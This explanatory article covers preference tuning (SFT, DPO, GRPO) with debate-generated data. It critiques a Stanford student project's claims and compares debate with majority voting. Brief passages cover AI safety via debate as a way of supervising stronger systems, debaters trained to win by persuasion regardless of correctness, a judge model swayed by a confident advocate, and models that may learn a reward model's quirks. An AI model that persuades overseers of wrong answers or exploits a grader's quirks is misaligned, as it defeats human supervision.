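# Debate between language models as a source of preference data, and how unchecked debate can harm the trained model

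## Preference tuning, debate and verification explained

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model, usually called agents, answer the same prompt, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Researchers first used debate to improve answers to questions as they came in. Some then used the answers as training data, sorting them into pairs of a better and a worse answer and training a model to favour the better one.

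Debate may turn up good answers that a single model would rarely produce alone. But the agents may also settle on a wrong answer, which then enters the data as the better one, and training moves the model towards it. In a small student experiment at Stanford, a model's win rate (the share of prompts on which a grader scores its answer above a reference model's) fell from 53 to 46 per cent after debate data was added to its training. Such a drop could come from the debate, the labels on the preference pairs or the training method, and telling these apart requires some knowledge of each.

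### From imitation to preference pairs

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This training alone does not make it good at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a raw model, names George W. Bush and then continues with calendar entries and other stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

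The first step of that further training is normally supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the collected examples. This makes the collected answers more probable, but the data includes no negative examples to show the model which answers to avoid.

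Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. These pairs are easier to collect than expert answers, since people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. In the older, two-stage method, developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number $r(x,y)$ meant to match how a human rater would value it. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' rewards and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

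One such reinforcement-learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt from the model and scores each of them. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO estimates the baseline from the group's scores, so it doesn't need a separate critic model, which is typically as large as the model being trained.

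### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began with the older objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model that does this best has a simple form. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. Now let $s(y)$ be the log-probability that a model gives answer $y$, minus the log-probability that the reference model gives it. For the best model, solving for the reward yields $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\,s(y) + \log Z(x)\,]$. The constant $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer.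 But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except that difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two models:

$$m = \beta\,\bigl[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,\bigr], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \text{the average of } -\log \sigma(m) \text{ over all preference pairs}.$$

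Here $s_\theta$ is the difference $s$ for the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the same model, taken right after SFT. The margin $m$ measures how strongly the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Training increases the margin. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, because a smaller shift in probabilities then produces the same margin.

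An invented pair makes the arithmetic concrete. The prompt asks for 17 × 6, the chosen answer works its way to 102 and the rejected one to 112. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and let the reference model give the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. (Such numbers are normal for answers several dozen tokens long, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up.)

| State of the trained model | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
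|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, identical to the reference | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Later, outcome A | −37 | −43 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Later, outcome B | −42 | −48 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

At the start the margin is zero, even though the model assigns the wrong answer about seven times the probability of the right one. In outcome A the chosen answer has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the margin is 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8)$, or 0.371. In outcome B the margin and the loss are the same, but the right answer is now about one-seventh as likely as before training, because the margin depends only on the wrong answer falling further. Lambert calls this pattern preference displacement and describes it as one of DPO's core issues. Some researchers have suggested that the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

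The size of each push also depends on the margin. The gradient for a pair is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start of the example and 0.31 once the margin reaches 0.8. If the margin had moved to −0.8 instead, the weight would be 0.69. DPO therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks against their labels. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because the model's output could degenerate without it.

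The loss has no term for whether the chosen answer is correct. If the two labels were swapped, the same steps would teach the model to prefer 112. A plain pair also doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is, so training treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one the same way.

### Why a model needs answers it would not give alone

All of these methods learn from answers that a model or person has already produced. If a model samples eight answers to a hard problem and all eight contain the same mistake, there is no correct answer to use as the chosen one in a preference pair. GRPO can't learn from them either, because eight equal rewards all match the group's average and the update is zero. Training therefore needs exploration, meaning answers or lines of reasoning that the model would rarely sample on its own.

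The cheapest source is a higher sampling temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* that a temperature of zero removes exploration, while a high one makes the final answers less consistent. A stronger model also works as a source, but Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multiagent Finetuning* that the student cannot easily surpass its teacher, large models are expensive to run, and the terms of commercial models often forbid the practice.

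Debate offers a third route. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form that most later work builds on. Each agent, a copy of the same model, first answers the question independently. It is then shown the other agents' answers and asked to update its own, and this step repeats for a set number of rounds. Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds, and the agents almost always ended on a shared answer, called the consensus answer.

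Debate might count as exploration because a model that has a rival solution in its prompt draws from a different distribution than a model that has only the question. Du and colleagues report cases in which every agent was wrong at first and the debate still ended on the right answer, which no vote among the first answers could have achieved. On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, a single agent was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a majority vote among independent agents 69.0 per cent, and debate 81.8 per cent. On grade-school word problems the advantage was smaller, with 85.0 per cent for debate and 81.0 per cent for the vote, and the error bars overlap. These figures are for the ChatGPT of early 2023. Du and colleagues also suggested that debate answers could serve as training data in a loop of self-improvement.

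According to the survey of earlier work in *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025), Liang and colleagues argued that a single model that keeps reconsidering its own answer soon settles on one line of reasoning, a problem they called degeneration-of-thought. Two debaters and a judge, they argued, keep more than one line of reasoning open.

However, when Subramaniam and colleagues fine-tuned a single model on answers that matched the debate's consensus, its performance on MATH, a set of competition problems, levelled off after one round of fine-tuning and then declined. The model had apparently become fixed on a narrow range of responses. They explain that consensus answers, though accurate, tend to resemble one another in style and method. To counter this, they trained several models on separate data so that the models diverged. Debate can thus widen the range of answers during the discussion and narrow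 it again when the models reach a consensus, so the effect depends heavily on which answers a project keeps.

### Three procedures under one name

In Du and colleagues' procedure, the agents cooperate and are meant to change their answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses "debate" for almost the opposite, a zero-sum game in which two agents each state an answer and take turns making short arguments before a human judge picks the winner. An agent that abandons its answer midway should lose, because switching concedes that the opponent's objection was good.

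The purpose differs too. Irving and colleagues wanted to help people supervise systems that know more than they do, and they rested the scheme on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They were careful to call that an empirical question. Later researchers have trained models for such contests. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a modified DPO on pairs of speeches, and both speeches in a pair defended the *same* side, so the chosen one was the more persuasive and not the more correct. The judge's accuracy nevertheless rose by 4 percentage points. (Their "win rate" is also a different quantity, the frequency with which one debater beats others.)

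The third use of the word "debate" is the loosest. Two or more models answer a prompt without seeing each other's text, and a scorer or a vote compares the results. The write-up of the Stanford experiment describes its method this way. The models don't revise their answers, so any exploration has to come from chance in the sampling or from differences between the models. Samanta and colleagues treat voting over independent answers as a special case of their framework, a debate with a single round. That is formally neat, but it removes the exchange of arguments on which the case for debate rests.

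From here on, "multi-agent debate" refers to the cooperative procedure with revision. Findings about one arrangement do not transfer to the others without further argument. For example, evidence that a judge benefits from hearing two opponents gives little reason to believe that three agents who reach agreement through discussion are right.

### Where the label comes from

Debate produces answers, but a preference pair also needs a decision about which answer is better. Projects differ widely in who or what makes that decision, and the possible sources can be ordered by how independent they are of the debate.

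The source of preference labels closest to the debate is the agents' own vote. Samanta and colleagues take the majority answer at the end of the debate and treat every response that reaches it as preferred and every other response as not preferred. Their training uses no known solutions. Subramaniam and colleagues also train on the majority answer, which they call "ground truth", in quotation marks. If most agents make the same error, the label will contain that error.

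A judge model is a language model that reads the competing answers or the whole debate and picks a winner. It takes no part in the debate, but the arguments can still influence its verdict. Arnesen and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo agreed 72 per cent of the time with a lone advocate that was defending the correct side in only half the cases, and they retrained the model on human verdicts before using it. Lambert notes that judge models are also known to favour long answers and text that resembles their own.

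A reward model normally takes only the prompt and one finished answer as input, so a confident opponent or a two-to-one majority cannot influence its score. It still makes errors, because it approximates what raters like, and raters can like a false answer.

Programs and known solutions provide the checks most independent of the debate. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up in which an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to the recorded solution and 0 otherwise. Persuasion and style have no effect on this check. But it covers only tasks with a recorded solution, and it tests the final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

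This order ranks the sources by their independence from the debate, which does not always match their accuracy. On easy arithmetic, a vote among agents may well be right more often than a reward model trained on conversation. But an outside source's errors do not come from the debate, so it has some chance of catching errors that do.

The literature uses "unverified" loosely. Some authors mean only that nobody consulted the correct answers, even if a judge or a reward model scored every response, while others mean that there was no check of any kind. The narrower sense is more useful, because training without correct answers and training without any check can fail for different reasons. A verifier is therefore any check outside the debate that accepts, rejects or scores an answer, whether it is a rule, a program run, a known solution, a reward model or a judge model. Debate is unverified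 if its outputs become training data without such a check. By this definition, the majority-vote methods of Samanta and Subramaniam are unverified. Arnesen and colleagues used no correct answers to train their debaters, but they did use a verifier, though one that could be persuaded.

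## A Stanford student project in which debate data lowered the win rate

The fall from 53 to 46 per cent comes from a final project that three students wrote in 2025 for CS224R, Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning. To make small language models reason better, they used debate to produce preference pairs, then trained the models further on verified answers, and finally used a reward model to pick the best of several answers after training. The win rate dropped after the debate stage and recovered after the training on verified answers. The students concluded that debate "must be paired with verification to avoid performance regressions". Their experiment gives very little support to this conclusion, though it may well be true.

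### The set-up and the results

In Stanford CS224R's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the instructors told every team to start from Qwen 2.5 0.5B Base, a raw model with half a billion parameters. Teams were to apply SFT with SmolTalk, a set of chat answers, then DPO with UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a less preferred answer. Each team then added its own extension.

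The instructors specified Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct as the reference model for the win rate and Nvidia's reward model Nemotron-70B as the grader. The two competing models each write one answer per test prompt.

The three students chose debate as their extension. They had the model in training, which they called the Solver, and an opponent, DeepSeek-V3, answer the same prompt. Both sampled at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer. A scorer rated the two answers, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer of a preference pair. The students trained the Solver on these pairs with DPO for one pass through the data, using a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 32 pairs and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

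In the next stage, which they called structured self-improvement, the Solver wrote new answers and a verifier accepted or rejected them. The students fine-tuned the Solver on the accepted ones. The last stage, reranking, involved no training. The Solver wrote several answers to each test prompt, and Nemotron-70B picked the one with the highest score.

| Stage | Win rate on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
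| DPO alone | 53% |
| With debate pairs | 46% |
| With debate pairs and verified self-improvement | 53% |
| The same, best of 6 answers | 70% |
| The same, best of 10 answers | 86% |

The students attribute the drop to "noisy or contradictory preference pairs produced by unverified debate agents". They think some pairs had the worse answer labelled as chosen, or ranked equivalent answers in opposite orders, so DPO trained the Solver in the wrong direction. They take the return to 53 per cent as a sign that even a modest amount of automatically verified data can undo the damage.

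The students added debate to a DPO model that was already weak. Its win rate was below the 60 per cent minimum that the Stanford CS224R instructors expected from DPO.

### No discussion, and a verifier already in place

The experiment tested what happens when a model trains on comparisons between its own answers and those of a different, much larger model. The two agents never read each other's answers, so its results cannot show whether discussion leads agents to a shared mistake.

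The word "unverified" doesn't fit either. In their results, the students describe the 46 per cent as the outcome of debate "without any verification". But in their method section, a reward model or a rule-based checker ranks the two answers, and their appendix names Nemotron-70B as the scorer for the debate pairs. If the appendix is right, the part of the experiment meant to show the harm of unverified debate used a verifier.

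This also makes the students' explanation hard to defend. Nemotron-70B graded the answers for the final win rate. If it had labelled the training pairs too, every chosen answer would have been better than its rejected partner by the same standard. A person might disagree with some of those labels, but training on them should, if anything, have raised the win rate. Contradictory labels would be just as hard to produce this way, because fixed scores can't rank answer A above answer B in one pair and below it in another.

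Noise could still enter in a weaker form. DPO ignores the size of the gap between two answers, so a large number of near-ties would teach the Solver little of value. The limit of 256 tokens may also have cut off longer answers, in which case the scores would reflect only their openings. Or the students may have labelled the pairs differently from how the appendix describes. A simple way to investigate any of these would be to have people, or a different reward model, judge a few hundred of the pairs and count how many had the wrong answer ranked first. The students report no such count, and they inferred the noise from the same drop in win rate that it was meant to explain.

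### What changed along with verification

Even if the debate data did do harm, the step from 46 back to 53 per cent does not isolate verification as the remedy. The students changed several things at once:

- The loss. The debate stage used DPO, while the appendix gives cross-entropy, the ordinary imitation loss of SFT, for the verified stage.
- The rejected answers. In the debate stage these came from the two agents, and in the verified stage from a weaker SFT model.
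- The amount and strength of training. The verified stage added two more passes through the data at five times the learning rate.

An extra round of SFT on the Solver's own answers might have raised the win rate even without a check on those answers. To find out, the students would have needed an arm with the same training on unfiltered answers. They would also have needed an arm that applied the verified stage directly to the DPO model, with no debate first. If that second arm had reached 60 per cent, the verified stage alone would have added seven points, and the debate pairs would still be lowering the final model's win rate by seven points, even though it had returned to 53.

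The verifier's threshold is also a problem. According to the appendix, the students kept answers with a reward of at least 0.8, but Stanford CS224R warned that Nemotron-70B's scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A fixed threshold therefore selects partly for prompts that tend to receive high scores. The threshold may also have been far above the usual range, since the sample answer in the instructions, a few lines about sightseeing in Paris, received −19.875, unless the students rescaled the scores, which they do not mention.

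After two extra stages of training, the model's win rate was the same as its baseline with DPO alone. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that debate with verification is better than no debate, and a developer who took the results at face value would have reason to skip both stages.

### Conflicting descriptions of the experiment

The write-up describes several parts of the experiment in ways that don't fit together, which makes it hard to know what the students ran.

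| Detail | One description | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| The Solver | Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion parameters | A "small-scale" model; the course required Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
| The opponent | Often a distilled version of the Solver | DeepSeek-V3, held fixed |
| Data for SFT | SmolTalk | An UltraFeedback set |
| Source of the DPO pairs | Answers to UltraFeedback prompts | Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles |
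| Rejected answer in a debate pair | The lower-scoring of the two agents' answers | The SFT model's answer |
| The verified stage | Proofs that a symbolic checker accepts | Ordinary answers above a reward threshold |
| Answers per prompt in reranking | 6 and 10 | 20 |
| Highest win rate | 86% | "nearly 100%" |

The size of the Solver matters most for interpreting the win rates. The students list eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 253-billion-parameter model take up 506 gigabytes. DPO's frozen reference model, the gradients and the optimiser would need further memory. The students could not have trained such a model on this hardware without a memory-saving method that they don't mention. It would also be strange for a model of that size to beat one with half a billion parameters only 53 per cent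 of the time. They most likely trained the small Qwen model, as the rules required, and used the large Nemotron only to generate data, but the write-up does not make this clear. The appendix also lists DeepSeek-V3 at 23 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's technical report gives 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

The second stage is equally unclear. The method section describes it as self-play theorem proving, in which the Solver proposes a conjecture, writes a proof and keeps it only if a symbolic checker accepts every step. That makes sense for formal mathematics, but it is hard to see how it would apply to UltraFeedback prompts such as a request to analyse virtual reality in employee training. Elsewhere the students write that they filtered the material with a reward model, which would mean this stage kept high-scoring answers. It is also unclear why they paired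 these with rejected answers, since a plain cross-entropy loss doesn't use them.

A separate table gives win rates of 77.5 to 97.8 per cent on five "challenging" examples. The course's definition counts each prompt as either won or lost, so these figures must come from many answers per prompt or from a different definition. The students selected the examples, and they do not explain why a model that wins on about half of all prompts would win so much more often on the hard ones.

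These errors prevent anyone from repeating the experiment, because a second team would have to guess which model to train and on which pairs. Such errors are common in coursework written to a deadline, though, and they don't prove that the 46 per cent is wrong.

### One reward model as both selector and grader

The two largest results, 70 and 86 per cent, come from reranking. Nemotron-70B scored the Solver's answers to each prompt, picked the highest-scoring one, and then graded it against the reference model's answer. In the course's evaluation procedure, the reference model answers in the ordinary way, and the students mention no reranking of its answers.

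This arrangement raises the win rate even if the model has learned nothing. Imagine that the Solver is an exact copy of the reference model. It writes $k$ answers to a prompt and the reference model writes one, all with the same sampling settings. Each of the $k+1$ answers is equally likely to receive the highest score, so the Solver's best answer wins with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+1}, \quad \text{which is 86 per cent for } k = 6 \text{ and 91 per cent for } k = 10.$$

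An untrained copy of the reference model would therefore be expected to do better under this procedure than the students' final model. The final model reached 86 per cent with ten answers, and the copy would reach that with six.

The three figures for the final model are also hard to reconcile. If a single answer has probability $p$ of beating the reference answer on some prompt, the best of $k$ answers wins with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Although $p$ differs from prompt to prompt, the average win rates for one and six answers limit the average for ten. Given 53 per cent for one answer and 70 per cent for six, ten answers could achieve at most about 79 per cent, and only if the Solver always wins on 49 per cent of the prompts and each answer has a 9 per cent chance on the rest. The reported 86 per cent is above that maximum. Either the students changed the prompts or the sampling settings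 between measurements, or the figures carry random errors of several percentage points. Either problem could also affect the gap between 53 and 46, which is only seven points.

Another student in the course, Hao (2025), observed the same effect of selection directly. In *Self Improvement variants on DPO*, Hao sampled five answers to each of 100 prompts and used the reward model to pick the best. This raised the win rate against an SFT model from 72 to 83 per cent without any training. Hao cautioned that a model tuned to one fixed reward model may learn that model's preferences, and that the gains might shrink under a different reward model or human raters.

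Reranking may still produce better answers if Nemotron-70B's scores track quality. The win rate can't establish this, because the same score picks the answer and decides the comparison, so an answer that scores well because of a quirk in the reward model also counts as a gain. One answer that the students present as a success suggests how far the scores can diverge from quality. The students praise the final model's answer to a question about graphics cards and sound cards as technically correct, but it opens by stating that both cards serve purposes in the computer's audio system, when graphics cards produce images.

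For this answer and two others, the students did use a separate grader, GPT-4, which scored each stage from 0 to 10. But three prompts are too few for a reliable comparison, and they left out the model trained on debate pairs without the later stages.

In the students' Countdown experiment, too, the same program selected and graded the answers, but there it was reasonable. In this puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The students trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B with a reinforcement-learning method and no debate, which raised the average reward from 0.200 to 0.284, and picking the best of 20 answers raised it to 0.324. Anyone can evaluate the expression and see whether it hits the target, so an answer that passes is correct whoever grades it, whereas an answer that a reward model scores highly may be wrong.

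### How many prompts a seven-point drop requires

The students don't report the number of test prompts for UltraFeedback, error bars or repeated runs. They give win rates in whole percentages, which would fit a test on 100 prompts, but rounding would also produce them. Readers can still calculate how many prompts the test would need to distinguish the drop from chance.

A win rate is an average of wins and losses. If a model's true win rate is $p$, the measured rate over $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the difference between two independently measured rates, the variances add up:

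$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47 + 0.46 \times 0.54}{n}} \approx \frac{0.705}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Test prompts | Standard error of the difference | The 7-point drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 1.0 |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 3.1 |

Researchers usually take a difference seriously only if it is at least about two standard errors. The drop would fall well short of that with 100 prompts, just reach it with 400, and be convincing with 1,000.

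The calculation treats the two models' results as independent. If the students tested both models on the same prompts, as seems likely, the standard error is probably smaller, because a prompt that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the other. If the two models had different outcomes on 30 per cent of the prompts, for example, the drop would be 1.3 standard errors with 100 prompts and 2.6 with 400. The students do not report the prompt-by-prompt results needed to calculate the actual figure.

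The recovery to 53 per cent is weak evidence of a real change, because three noisy measurements often show a fall followed by a rise. If all three models had the same true win rate of around 50 per cent, the highest and lowest results from three independent tests on 100 prompts each would differ by 8.5 points on average, which is more than the seven-point range the students found.

The uncertainty discussed so far comes only from the choice of test prompts and the random sampling of answers to them. The order of the data and the answers sampled for the preference pairs also vary between training runs, so two models trained by the same recipe can have different win rates. A larger test set doesn't reduce this variation, and measuring it would require repeated training runs.

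Hao's results suggest how unstable such measurements can be. In one table, a model beats the plain DPO model 67 per cent of the time, but the next table gives 59.75 per cent for what appears to be the same pair of models. The gap is again about seven points, with no change in training to account for it.

### Answers from a foreign model, and more DPO

Chance alone could therefore explain the drop if the test was small. If the drop was real, the debate data might have caused it even if every label was correct. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than the model the students probably trained, so it would have written most of the higher-scoring answers. Style alone could then distinguish chosen from rejected answers, and the Solver could lower the DPO loss by moving away from its own style without learning what made DeepSeek-V3's answers better.

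Hao had the same problem without debate. He paired the preferred answers from UltraFeedback, which other language models had written, with rejected answers from his own SFT model for all 61,000 training prompts, expecting the contrast to help. The loss fell quickly and the margin grew far larger than in ordinary DPO, but the model won only 10 to 15 per cent of comparisons with the plain DPO model. Hao concluded that the task had been too easy and the model had learned to treat anything unlike its own output as good. The model can't use this shortcut with ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, because both answers come from other models.

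The win rate against plain DPO depended heavily on the proportion of such pairs. When they made up 20 per cent of the data, it started at 62 per cent and fell to 48 per cent by the end of training. With 10 per cent, it rose to 67 per cent. These are single runs, and the two conflicting tables show that the measurements are unstable, but a fall in the win rate from 67 or 48 per cent to 10 per cent is too large to attribute to noise.

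The diagram in the debate project's write-up shows nearly the same construction, with the best agent's answer as chosen and the SFT model's answer as rejected. If the students built their pairs that way, the win rate could have fallen even if every preference label was correct, and a verifier that only checks which answer is better would not have prevented the drop. The students do not report how many debate pairs they used or whether they mixed them with ordinary ones, so we can't use Hao's results to estimate how large the effect would have been.

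The additional training could also have been harmful by itself. The students describe each stage as building on the one before, which suggests that the debate model went through more DPO than the baseline. In *SFT, DPO & RLOO on UltraFeedback & Countdown with Off-Policy Replay*, Gao took a model that had finished DPO and trained it for two more passes on up to 20,000 pairs it had already seen. Its score on UltraFeedback fell from 0.61 to 0.54, the same seven-point drop, with no debate and no new labels. In a later, harder evaluation, with far fewer repeated pairs and other changed settings, Gao measured 0.1125 without the extra training and 0.1050 with it. These differences may also be noise, but the debate students might have seen the same decline if they had trained longer on the original pairs.

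A student project could have made a better comparison. *Scaling DPO with Synthetic Preferences for Instruction Following Language Models* trained one DPO model on pairs of answers sampled from Qwen 2.5 0.5B and labelled by Nemotron-70B, and another on the original UltraFeedback pairs. Both started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the initial weights could not explain a difference between them. A test of debate could do the same, with equal numbers of pairs and training steps in each arm. One arm would use pairs from two different models, and another would use pairs written by the Solver alone, with the same reward model labelling both. If the win rate fell only in the first arm, that would suggest the cause was the answers the Solver had not written. To test for label noise, the experimenters could reverse a known share of the labels in a third arm and see whether the win rate fell by a similar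 amount.

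## How debate produces right and wrong candidate answers

The Stanford project involved no discussion between agents, but other researchers have recorded every agent's answer in every round of a debate. In their experiments, discussion often raises the accuracy of the group's final answers by a few percentage points, but on some tasks it lowers it. The agents usually end up agreeing, sometimes on a wrong answer.

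### How a debate ends

*Debate, Train, Evolve* adds a stopping rule to Du and colleagues' rounds of reading and revising. The debate ends as soon as all the answers match, which can happen before any discussion. Otherwise the agents continue for up to five rounds, and if they still disagree, the majority answer becomes the final answer.

Suppose three agents answer 48, 48 and 54, and the correct answer is 54. A majority vote would choose 48. In a debate, the third agent may persuade the other two to switch to 54, or it may switch to 48 itself, leaving no agent with the correct answer. Both debates end in unanimous agreement, so agreement alone doesn't show whether the final answer is correct.

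### The choice of agents, rounds and temperature

Adding agents helps only up to a point. *Debate, Train, Evolve* tested groups of one to seven Qwen models, and three agents achieved 85 to 95 per cent of the largest gain. Four or five agents often did best on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, while two were enough for easy science questions. The researchers measured these gains against a single agent, so the figures include any gain that a simple vote without discussion would have produced.

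The weakest model gained most from debate. With three agents, accuracy on GSM-Plus rose from 42.0 to 53.3 per cent for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 71.8 to 77.3 per cent for one with 14 billion. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 69.2 to 68.5 per cent.

Most of the benefit of discussion comes from the first round. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four agents discuss maths, science and general-knowledge questions for five rounds. The majority answer was correct on 76.1 per cent of the questions before discussion and 78.1 per cent after one round. Over the next four rounds it never rose above 78.4 per cent.

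The agents also need to start with different answers. Copies of one model at temperature zero would normally all give the same first answer, so the debate would end immediately under the procedure above. Zhao and colleagues therefore sampled from plain copies at temperature 0.7. Some groups in *Debate, Train, Evolve* combined one agent at temperature 1.0 with two at zero. Different models can disagree even at temperature zero, and so can copies of one model after small random changes to their weights.

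### Debate against a vote at similar cost

A debate takes more compute than a vote among the same agents, because each round adds new answers and every agent must read the others' text. A fair comparison therefore needs more independent answers for the vote.

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion alone. Choi, Zhu and Li put it forward in *Debate or Vote* (2025). As Zhao and colleagues summarise the result, agents that mix each other's answers without any signal in favour of the truth do not move towards it on average. If $Q_t$ is the total weight that the agents place on the correct answer after round $t$, then

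$$\mathbb{E}[\,Q_{t+1} \mid \text{the debate so far}\,] = Q_t.$$

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. For example, suppose two of three agents start with the right answer, and in every round each agent copies one of the three previous answers at random. On average, two-thirds of the agents are still right after each round, but the copying eventually makes them unanimous. They then have a one-third chance of agreeing on the wrong answer, whereas a majority vote on their first answers would always have been right.

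*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) reports that Choi and colleagues also compared debate with voting and found that voting accounts for most of the gains.

Debate can do better than random copying if good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. Zhao and colleagues work out how strong this tendency must be. In their model, discussion moves the group towards the right answer only if that answer's share of the new support is larger than the share it already holds. For example, a right answer with 75 per cent of the support needs more than 75 per cent of the new support to increase its share.

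Researchers tested whether arguments move agents towards the right answer. They took saved debates in which agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, and changed only the peer messages that one agent read. In one test, they removed every stated answer from a correct and an incorrect piece of reasoning of equal length. The agent favoured the right answer more after reading the correct reasoning than after the incorrect reasoning, for both models and both question sets. In another test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5 to 65.5 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because an agent that simply followed its peers would also have improved.

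The effect of discussion also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B gained little or nothing over a vote on the first answers, while the newer Qwen3-4B did gain.

To compare the two methods using similar amounts of computation, Zhao and colleagues gave the vote 20 independent answers and ran the debate among four copies of the same model. Averaged over eight sets of questions, Qwen3-4B scored 74.8 per cent with debate and 71.6 per cent with the vote. But most of this difference comes from a set of only 60 questions on moral reasoning, where debate scored 50 per cent and the vote 30. Without that set, the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. When the researchers reran the debate on it with five random seeds, the average score was 67.7 per cent, which suggests that the result of a single run on that set is unreliable. They did not rerun the vote.

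The other model, OLMo-3-7B, averaged 60.1 per cent with debate and 58.2 with the vote, but debate did worse on four of the eight question sets, including both maths sets. Debate's advantage over voting on these questions is therefore small and uneven when both use a similar amount of computation.

### Whether discussion finds new answers

A developer who wants training data may care less about the final vote than about whether any agent produced a right answer. Zhao and colleagues tracked this for four groups of Qwen3-4B agents on five sets of questions. One group used unmodified copies of the model, and the other three used copies with slightly altered weights.

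| Round | Majority answer correct | At least one agent correct | All four agents agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 76.1% | 84.0% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 85.3% | 72.1% |
| 2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 79.6% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 79.3% | 95.8% |

The share of questions with at least one right answer rose by 1.3 points after the first exchange, so discussion does produce a few new right answers. The share then fell in every later round and ended well below where it started. Even the early rise may not favour debate, since it took four more answers from the agents, and four more independent answers might have raised the share as much.

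Discussion can correct a wrong group answer, whether or not any agent was right at first, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one experiment with 300 questions, a vote on the agents' first answers was right on 217. On 35 of the remaining questions, at least one agent had the right answer but was outvoted, and discussion corrected 16 of these. On the other 48, no agent was right at first, and discussion produced the right answer to 2. It also turned 6 right answers into wrong ones. The final score was 217 + 16 + 2 − 6 = 229, or 76.3 per cent.

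Debate thus worked mainly by helping the agents choose better among answers they had already found. Similarly, in the larger comparison, the group ended with the right answer in 7 to 10 per cent of cases when no agent was right at first, and in 41 to 53 per cent when at least one agent was right but outvoted. Some of the right answers that first appeared during debate may also be luck, because three of the five sets were multiple choice and an agent that abandons a wrong option can pick the right one by chance.

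Using different agents is another way to explore more answers. Zhao and colleagues made hundreds of slightly altered copies of a model and chose four that solved different practice questions. At least one of the four gave a right first answer on 84.9 per cent of questions, compared with 83.0 per cent for unaltered copies. In repeated runs, debates among the chosen agents scored 1.5 points higher with Qwen3-4B and 2.0 points higher with OLMo-3-7B. This method needs known solutions to the practice questions. A variant that relied only on agreement among the copies gained about one point with each model.

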